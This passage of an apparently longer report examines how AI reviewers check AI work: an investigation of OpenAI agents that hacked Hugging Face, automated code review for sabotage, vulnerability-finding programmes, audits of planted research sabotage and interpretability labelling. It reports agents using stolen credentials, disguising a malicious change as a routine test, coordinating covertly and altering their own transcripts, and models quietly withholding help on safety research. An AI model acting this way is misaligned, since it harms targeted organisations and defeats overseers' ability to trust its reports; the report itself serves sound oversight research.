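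The humans read these reports, checked some of the excerpts, read many messages themselves and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They also read some randomly chosen passages. But the analysis agents' random selections came only from entries that the model had already listed, so those selections could not reveal anything the model had missed.

The researchers used simple text patterns to sort the messages into types, such as questions and results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted them by project. Terra could not reliably tell two of the main projects apart, so the researchers merged those two in their graphs.

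Even with this much help, the humans ran out of time, and for three of the twelve behaviours they could not read and use much of the analysis. The search for agents that thought of alerting a human was easier to handle because it produced only ten hits. Between three and six of these were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

### Small checks

On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how many relevant transcripts the search had missed, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six.

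The sample of fifteen messages was small, but it was enough to show that the transcripts were missing much of the activity. If they had covered 80% of it, the chance of finding the authors of six or fewer of the messages would have been below one in a thousand. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and assembled a much larger set for the third visit.

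According to a post by Greenblatt, the team learned only from the new data, on the third visit, how the agents had organised their projects, which agent had coordinated many of them, and that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the team had known that agents talked about holds and vetoes, but not whether this was real coordination or "some sort of weird play-acting".

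The check worked because it compared two records with different origins. OpenAI had selected the transcripts with search terms, but the messages came from a copy of the board. That copy included messages from agents whose transcripts the search had missed. The task also suits a model because the author of a message is hard to find. Once the model finds the command that wrote the message, a person can easily confirm the author by looking at that command.

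The table shows this check on the final set, along with two others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Question | Sample | Yes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message's author among the transcripts? | 100 messages | 99 | 95% to nearly 100% |
| Do they include the action that wrote it? | 100 messages | 93 | 86% to 97% |
| Had the agent received work that began with one particular coordinator? | 30 agents | 9 | 15% to 49% |
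| Is the estimated time of an action right to within a few minutes? | 10 actions | 10 | 69% to 100% |

The third row measures how far one agent's orders spread. The striking examples that analysis agents picked out could not show this. Even the low end of the range implies well over 100 agents.

The last row concerns the order of events. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds. But the tests mostly covered stretches with many known times, and an error that shifted all the known times equally would not have changed the results.

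OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions, ten from moments when an agent had seen a clock and ten from between such moments. The estimated times were right to within seconds for the first ten and to within minutes for the others. These 20 checks could reveal a systematic error that the 139,000 internal tests could not. They are too few to rule out occasional large errors, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some estimates may be wrong by hours.

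### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

An early search for deception also missed the altered transcripts. A later search designed to find them found 96, about 7% of the total, but still missed several, including one from the agent that had started the message board. All the alterations the researchers saw were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

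Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, points out a related weakness. A model that reads documents to answer questions answers those questions, while a person who reads them also comes up with new ones. The investigation's overlapping searches gave it some protection against this. For instance, a search for agents deleting messages found a communication channel that the search for such channels had missed.

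The analysis was itself too long to check properly. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take one person more than 50 hours to read at three minutes a page. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says their reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

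The evidence was hard for humans to read too. The agents wrote their messages as folder names, which had a length limit, so they used a dense shorthand. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Its author was asking for help because nothing else in the program it had to attack used the faulty code's output. Until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a group project, but it was part of an agent's name.

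In breast screening or document review, a human reviewer can usually judge an item by looking at it. Here, a person might not understand an excerpt without reading a lot of the surrounding transcript. Asking an analysis agent to explain the context saves time, but then the person is relying on the same model whose work needs checking. Human review of excerpts therefore provides weaker evidence here than human review does in those fields. Claims about who wrote a message or when are more trustworthy, because a person can confirm them without interpreting the agent's intentions.

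### Sympathy with the agents under review

The most worrying errors were biased in the agents' favor. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. They suspect this made their picture of the agents' reasoning and deception too charitable. It may also have made the agents' achievements and teamwork look more impressive than they were.

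The main example is an agent that broke into Hugging Face and used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of the company's private code repositories. The agent described the change as a routine diagnostic test. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the first agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive.

The researchers then had another analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem. It noted that the attacker had approval from the board and that, for all the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. But "the board" was the message board, so the approval came from other agents in the scheme. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

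A manager who saw only the two reviews would probably have concluded that the incident was less serious than the first review suggested, when it was more serious. The researchers saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied or deliberately played the incident down. A milder second review is not always wrong. In another case, an analysis agent argued that an attacker who wanted to look "less suspicious" was trying to get past an automatic filter rather than a person, which may well have been true.

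A second opinion from the same model is weak evidence because whatever misled the first reviewer will probably mislead the second. Both read a transcript in which the attacker explains why its actions are reasonable, and both have the same tendency to accept the explanation. Suppose a model recognises 70% of malicious acts and wrongly calls 5% of harmless acts malicious. If an act has a 50% chance of being malicious, a verdict of "harmless" lowers that chance to 24%. A second "harmless" verdict from an independent reviewer with the same error rates would lower it to 9%. But if the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict nine times out of ten and judges independently the rest of the time, its "harmless" verdict would lower the chance only to 23%.

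Asking the reviewing model a different question would help more than asking the same one twice. When asked "How concerning is this?", the model may weigh the agent's excuses. A person could look up the answers to more specific questions, such as "Whose credentials did the agent use, who owned the repository, and did the owner approve the change?" A reviewer could also see the agent's actions without its reasoning, which would remove the excuses, but in METR's earlier tests, hiding the reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect.

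The researchers could also have measured the bias. Sol had already scored thousands of entries for importance, and a person could have scored 50 of them without seeing Sol's scores or explanations. If the differences between the person's scores and Sol's had a standard deviation of one point, 50 entries would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.3 points. At ten minutes each, this would have taken about eight of the team's 180 hours, though entries that needed a lot of context would have taken longer.

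### The authors' defence and outside criticism

Wijk and colleagues state three limitations of relying on analysis agents. The agents probably made errors that nobody caught. Their biases probably influenced the researchers' impressions, since the agents chose which anecdotes the researchers read. The method also offered no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately deceived them. Such deception was plausible because Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved.

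The researchers think that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But they say that nobody had enough time, and that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in six days. Even 100 full-time readers would have needed about four months to read the transcripts once.

Albergotti objects that there were too few people and too little time. More of both would have improved the checking, though models would still have been needed. The team could have used the analyses it had no time to read, and repeated earlier experiments on the full set of transcripts. The team added some anecdotes after leaving OpenAI's offices, when it could no longer look at the transcripts. In one case, the researchers could not say whether an agent had gone through with an experiment that risked its own task, because the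 analysis agent's account was unclear.

The choice of model is harder to defend. Sloan warns that a sneaky model could read all the messages and report that it found nothing wrong. That report would have failed here, since Hugging Face already knew about the attack and the researchers could read the messages themselves. Leaving out only the worst episodes would have been much harder to detect. Cotra concedes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the method was "completely not robust to that", though she does not think Sol was holding back.

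A model from another company would have had less reason to protect OpenAI's agents, but it might have refused to read material about hacking. Sol's safety filters got in the way until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI would also probably have objected to sending its models' private reasoning to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's computers would have avoided both problems. Models from different developers still share many errors, but even a weaker model, run on a small random sample, could have shown whether Sol was consistently leaving something out.

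Critics have also questioned the investigation's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the causes of the behaviour, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The result of the message check, 99 authors out of 100, therefore applies to one message board in one week.

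In reply, the researchers can point out that six of their seven agreed questions closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI also gave them far more access than it first planned, inviting them back twice and providing the larger set of transcripts after their check exposed the gap. They could not experiment on the main model, but OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

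OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so outside readers must rely on paraphrases for some of the evidence. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment apart from the free model use. But they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

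## Code review for sabotage and security flaws

In the Hugging Face investigation, people could confirm who had written a message by looking up a command in a log. Code often allows an even better check, because a reviewer who suspects a fault can run the program. How much this helps depends on the kind of fault. An *accidental bug* is a mistake that makes a program do something its author did not intend. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, for instance to read other people's data. *Sabotage* is a fault that somebody introduces on purpose. A missing password check is a vulnerability whoever wrote it, but it is sabotage only if the author left it out on purpose, and a reviewer cannot read that from the code.

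Sabotage is harder to measure than accidental bugs or vulnerabilities. Tests and user complaints expose many accidental bugs, and a working attack proves that a vulnerability is real. A saboteur, however, tries to make the damage look like an ordinary mistake, and has no reason to report it if a reviewer misses it. Known cases are also too rare to test a reviewer on. Researchers therefore plant the faults themselves, just as they simulate attacks to test the monitoring of agents.

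### CriticGPT

OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind with ordinary bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

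Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed code without help, spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who did not know the source of a critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the figure was 63%.

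Both sets of bugs probably favoured the humans. For the inserted set, the contractors had picked bugs that a model tended to miss, and a person had already caught each of the natural bugs. The models' lead is therefore credible, but only over contractors like these. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the models. The test also used short pieces of code, so it provides little evidence about faults that depend on several files.

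The models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. In the human-model teams, contractors edited CriticGPT's critique, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those people wrote alone.

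OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When people re-reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison mixes two effects, because CriticGPT's output determined which answers people reread and also showed them what to look for. Some reviewers may simply have believed the critiques, as radiologists sometimes believed wrong suggestions. OpenAI could have separated these effects by having people reread the same answers without the critiques.

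### Automated reviewers in everyday use

By late 2025, a model was reviewing every pull request (a proposed change to shared code that needs approval before it is merged) at OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier model reviewers usually had access to only the changed lines, while OpenAI's can search the whole codebase and run code. In OpenAI's tests, the wider access helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

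OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By its reasoning, a comment is worth making if the following sum is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose it takes five minutes to check a review comment, and a false alarm wastes another ten. If the bug would have wasted an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would have wasted ten minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. For sabotage that would ruin a month of work (160 hours), a chance of about 1 in 640 is enough.

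A model tuned for everyday review comments will therefore leave out many suspicions that are worth checking when looking for sabotage. OpenAI lets developers adjust the balance between missed flaws and false alarms with written instructions, so a company could run the same model a second time to collect weaker suspicions and send them to security staff, who expect most of them to be wrong. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction between training and everyday review. The checks it uses to train its coding models aim to catch as many errors as possible, since a false alarm in training does not interrupt a person.

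Other reviewers make the tradeoff differently. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system with Anthropic's Claude Code on 1,505 reference comments.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |

These precision figures are probably too low, because the reference set is unlikely to include every real problem. That explains the low recall less well, since every system found less than a third of the known problems. Older tools that check code against fixed rules also raise many false alarms. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, 328 of 433 alarms from these tools were false, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). The true share was probably above 90%, because the researchers had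 to exclude many false alarms whose code was incomplete or inaccessible.

### What authors' responses leave out

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

These percentages roughly measure precision and contain no information about the bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI did test recall, but only on problems that people had already identified. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real.

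The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues found similar response rates to review comments on Codex's code and on human code. They take this as a sign that the reviewer is still effective on Codex's code, though they call such comparisons proxies. But a flaw that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing would produce no comment, so it would not lower the response rate.

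Response rates are also a poor measure of precision. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that developers engaged with 32% to 61% of bot reviews, depending on the tool, and attributed the spread to how teams use the tools. Tools with low engagement typically run inside automated pipelines, where fewer people reply. The measure is even worse for sabotage, because the code's author decides whether a comment deserves a response. An author who planted a flaw could dismiss a correct comment about it, and the company's statistics would count that comment as a false alarm. Someone other than the author should decide whether comments about serious flaws can be dismissed.

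Even when the author changes the code, the problem may remain. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, followed 441 review comments through artificial histories of small Python programs. A rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Alenezi instead attached small tests to each comment and reran them whenever the code they depend on changed. This reduced the error rate to between 11% and 13%, and the tests caught 80% to 88% of the problems that came back after a repair. A rule that stopped testing after the first success caught none of these. Because the histories were artificial, the percentages may not apply to real projects.

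Meta uses automated review to decide which code changes need human review. Its RADAR system approves changes that it scores as low-risk, leaving people more time for the others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR chose them because they looked safe, so both rates would probably have been low even if its review had caught no faults. Both rates also reflect only faults that somebody noticed, and a saboteur would try to avoid causing a reversal or an incident.

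### Pull-request monitoring at Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes three checks on its own code. A person reviews each change before it enters a shared codebase. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Where appropriate, automated tests then check that new infrastructure code has not broken a security rule. For example, if two machines must not be able to send each other data, a test checks that they can't.

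Comparing a change with its stated purpose is a sensible way to look for sabotage because the model does not have to guess anyone's motives. If a change described as a correction to a log message also alters who can read a database, a person should ask why. The security tests check what the system does, so their results do not depend on how innocent the code looks, but each test covers only the rule it checks.

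Anthropic says the automatic review mainly covers infrastructure code, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently. Research code therefore gets less protection, even though sabotage of safety research would be most likely to occur there.

Human review may also be weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks an employee to approve an unfamiliar command before running it. Anthropic considers this review weak, probably because employees see almost nothing malicious and stop being careful. Most employees also let the agent change code without asking. People who review pull requests see malicious changes just as rarely, so they may miss more than a test with many planted faults would suggest.

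By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, The Next Web reports. A Claude model therefore often reviews code that a Claude model wrote, which makes human review and security tests more important. Anthropic could measure how well the model and human reviews catch faults by planting harmless ones, as long as it kept them from being merged.

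### Project Glasswing

Finding a vulnerability helps only after someone has confirmed it, reported it to the software's maintainers, and given them time to fix it. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let about 50 partner organisations search their code with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Outsiders cannot follow what happened to most of these flaws. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without any public record.

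Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain, and publishes a ledger of the results. The figures below come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that has tracked the ledger.

| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
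| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Over these 55 days, Anthropic added about 215 findings a day and recorded one fix every three or four days. Most of the delay came before maintainers heard about the flaws, although VulnCheck concludes that the project is overwhelming them. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 2,096 findings, or 8%, as reported to maintainers, who had little chance to fix the rest.

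Checking the findings was the first bottleneck. If an expert needs two hours for each, 37,966 findings would take about 76,000 hours, or some 40 years of full-time work. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic has conceded that having people check every finding did not scale. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects, which VulnCheck says shifts the checking to the projects' maintainers.

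The ledger exaggerates how slow repairs are. Anthropic updates it only in occasional batches, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger listed as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a newer tally, in which maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities (12%) across 680 open-source projects, compared with 0.6% of the findings in the ledger. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts, but most of the flaws were still open by either measure.

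Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, giving maintainers time to work on a flaw before the technical details become public. A short deadline discourages delay, but it will be hard to meet for a volunteer who receives twenty reports at once and first has to find out which are real.

Anthropic's stated precision, which it calls the true-positive rate, rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. VulnCheck doubts this rate because so many findings are duplicates or withdrawn. Duplicates are a weak objection, since a flaw that two people find is still a flaw, though a second report wastes a maintainer's time. How Anthropic chose which findings to check matters more, because if its staff started with the most convincing ones, the rate among the unchecked findings is probably lower.

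### Machine-written reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, confirmed a much lower share of reports. VulnCheck gives the outcome of 34 OSS Scanner reports about curl. The maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, and had not yet assessed nine. All six confirmed flaws were of low severity, although Anthropic had announced thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws when it launched Glasswing.

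Of the 25 reports with a verdict, 24% described a real vulnerability (95% confidence interval about 9% to 45%). That is far below 94.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Specialists have searched curl's code for years, so few serious flaws may remain. Some of the rejected reports may also describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. Still, the result shows that precision at one stage of review is a poor guide to precision at another. If each report took two hours to assess, the maintainers spent about eight hours per confirmed low-severity flaw.

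### Exploits and failing tests

Maintainers spend much of that time working out whether a report is true. Someone might report that a certain input makes a program reveal part of its memory. To check this from the text alone, a maintainer has to trace the input through the code and confirm that no earlier step blocks it. If the report includes a script that sends the input and prints the leaked memory, the maintainer can run it in an isolated environment and see the result in minutes.

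Suppose a model produces 1,000 findings, of which 250 are real, and a person needs two hours to check each by reading. The company could instead require a working exploit with every report. Suppose the model can write one for 60% of the real flaws, and for 2% of the false ones it writes a script that seems to work but proves nothing. A person can run and read each script in 15 minutes.

| | All findings | Only those with an exploit |
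|---|---|---|
| Reports to check | 1,000 | 165 |
| Hours of checking | 2,000 | 41 |
| Real flaws confirmed | 250 | 150 |
| Time per confirmed flaw | 8 hours | 16 minutes |

Requiring an exploit cuts the human time spent per confirmed flaw by a factor of about thirty, but it also excludes 100 real flaws. These make up 12% of the 835 findings without an exploit and are still worth fixing. A company could rank those 835 findings by severity and have people spend some of the time saved reviewing them, starting with the most severe.

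A person still has to read the script, because it may work only under conditions that never occur in practice. A test can also cover too little. In one of Alenezi's examples, a reviewer points out that a program accepts a quantity of −3, when it should accept only positive numbers. The programmer then blocks negative numbers but not zero, so a test using −3 passes even though the fault is only partly fixed.

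A tool that cannot produce an exploit can still show people where to look. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, a system that searches new versions of programs for backdoors (hidden ways to get in). The test versions differed from earlier ones by 1,589 to 2.1 million lines. LILY's reports pointed to 12 lines or fewer on average, which a person can read in a few minutes, and every report included code that revealed the backdoor. The reports only help with backdoors that LILY detects.

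### Planted sabotage in research projects

Running the code helps reviewers less when the code is for an experiment. A program that transfers files has a known correct result, but researchers run an experiment because they don't know the result. Sabotaged research code may run without errors and still lead to the wrong conclusion.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested whether auditors can catch sabotage. A researcher at Redwood Research carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated most of them aiming for a wrong main conclusion, which gave ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones. The researcher recorded all 33 faults, so the testers had an answer key. They classed 17 as major because these would seriously distort the main result if left uncorrected.

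Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full code, the final report and a log of the work. They could use AI assistants, received two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, and could rerun experiments with unlimited computing. They knew that about half the projects were sabotaged. Nine AI models audited the same projects alone and could not run anything.

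The table compares the human auditors with three of the strongest models. In the first column, 50% would be guessing.

| Auditor | Rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one | Faults fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% | 32% |

The human auditors scored 59% at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, which is not significantly better than chance (confidence interval 37% to 77%). The models probably identified more faults than the humans, but with only ten experiments, the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. The models' lead in telling the projects apart is less certain.

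The comparison is also uneven. People had more help and could run experiments, but they could use only models released by June 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1, so the study cannot show whether people would improve on the newest models' audits. It also cannot show what people can do alone, because nobody audited without AI. The CriticGPT experiment compared people, models and teams of the two, but on short pieces of code. The teams' main advantage over the model was that people removed false claims. Removing false claims would not raise Shenoy's identification score, because auditors could submit five guesses and lost nothing for wrong ones.

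Finding one fault often did little to help the auditors find the others. In one project with three major faults, four of five people fully identified the same fault and the fifth partly identified it, but nobody found the other two. If a company had corrected only the fault they found and then accepted the project, the project's conclusion could still have been wrong.

Combining audits raised the score. Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for a partly correct diagnosis, and on this measure one human audit scored 22% on average. Taking the best answer for each fault from two human audits raised the score to 34%, and using all three to six audits of each project raised it to 47%. Two audits by Fable 5.1 together scored 45%. Sol fully identified two faults that no person had even partly identified, and people fully identified one that every model missed. But to achieve the pooled scores in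 practice, somebody would have to pick the correct diagnosis out of as many as 30 guesses. Even all the human and AI audits combined did not fully identify 13 of the 33 faults, five of them major.

The auditors' suspicions would be nearly useless on their own at a realistic base rate of sabotage. Auditors gave at least a 50% chance of sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, they would work 15,000 hours, correctly flag about 55 projects and wrongly flag more than 3,400. Many of the false alarms arise because honest research also contains mistakes and odd decisions. Unexpected results are not a reliable warning sign either, since researchers who predicted the results of six of the honest experiments were fully right only about 40% of the time.

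The saboteur had to attack every project, but a real saboteur could wait for a good opportunity. When Shenoy and colleagues counted only the attacks that the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch, no person or model identified any of the faults, even partly. This subset contained only two distinct attacks, so the evidence is weak. People were still at least as suspicious of those projects as of the other sabotaged ones, so an auditor might sense that something is wrong without being able to say what.

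A company can follow up on such a suspicion by rerunning the experiment. Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker but more trusted model repeat the work without seeing the original results, though they did not test this. They also cite *ResearchArena*, another 2026 benchmark, where monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe what the researcher had built, but still missed some attacks.

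The study had only one saboteur, a human, so it cannot show how often AI models would attempt sabotage or how well they would do it. Shenoy and colleagues cite tests in which models did not sabotage safety research on their own. They also cite an OpenAI report that its models had withheld help in internal safety research without disclosing it. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when OpenAI described them as safety research than when it gave the model matching tasks without that description. Comparing matched tasks can reveal a pattern that no reviewer would notice in a single piece of code, but it does not identify which pieces of work are worse than they should be.

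## Choosing interpretability findings for human study

A code reviewer who suspects a fault can often check by running the program. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what a model computes internally, seldom have such a direct check. Between input and output, a language model computes long lists of unlabeled numbers called *activations*, and few people can judge what any of them represents.

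A *neuron* is a unit that produces one of these numbers and is active when the number is far from zero. A *feature* is any pattern in the activations that tracks something recognisable, such as legal language, and can involve many neurons. A *probe*, like those in the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, searches the activations for one thing its makers chose in advance.

A model has far too many neurons and activations for people to inspect them all. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a search for neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. There were about a million candidates, too many to test the effect of each. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need more than 80 years of full-time work just to look at them. There are even more activations, because the model computes new ones for every token.

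Reading a model's text may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely towards monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour.

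### Automated labels

Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons respond to several. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), separate networks that break activations down into features.

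This produced more features than people could label. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how researchers in 2023 used AI models to label them instead, with early successes such as a feature for "God" in a toy model with 512 neurons.

The basic method has changed little. Software runs the model on a large body of text and collects the passages where a unit is most active. A second model reads these passages, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in new passages, and the description's score measures how well these predictions match the unit's real activity.

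*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prints the instructions for the labelling model in a current system of this kind. Labels should be specific, but not so specific that they no longer fit most of the examples. A typical label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, is "words related to safety and security", which describes one of 16,384 features in a single layer of a small model.

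Newer methods let the labelling model run experiments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had agents study the neurons of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Given an agent's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

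In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activity with values guessed from the description. For strong activity, the guessed values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating agents for a related purpose, because a single reading of the top examples often misses some of a neuron's meanings.

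Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons are clear enough to study directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. If this is right, auditors can skip training an SAE, but they still have to choose which neurons to look at.

### Why a high-scoring label can mislead

Testing a neuron's label on random text can miss that the label is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "password" but is labeled "computer security". Most random passages concern neither, so someone using the label would correctly predict that the neuron will be inactive. Passages about firewalls would expose the error, but a random sample contains few of them.

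The base rate matters here too. If a judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate the neuron and 5% of those that don't, and the neuron is active in 1% of ordinary passages, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks will activate it.

Labels also usually describe what activates a neuron and leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated label does not mention John, so an auditor who searched the labels for that name would miss the neuron.

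A label can also fail on new data. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which a neuron's description changed with the dataset used to produce it. An auditor studying how a model behaves as a coding agent should therefore be wary of labels based on ordinary web text.

### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole activation in English, with no list of features to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's version in May. Its two modules both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

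The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close. If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the quality measure is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

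This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalised large changes in the verbaliser's output. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Both barely reduced the score, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

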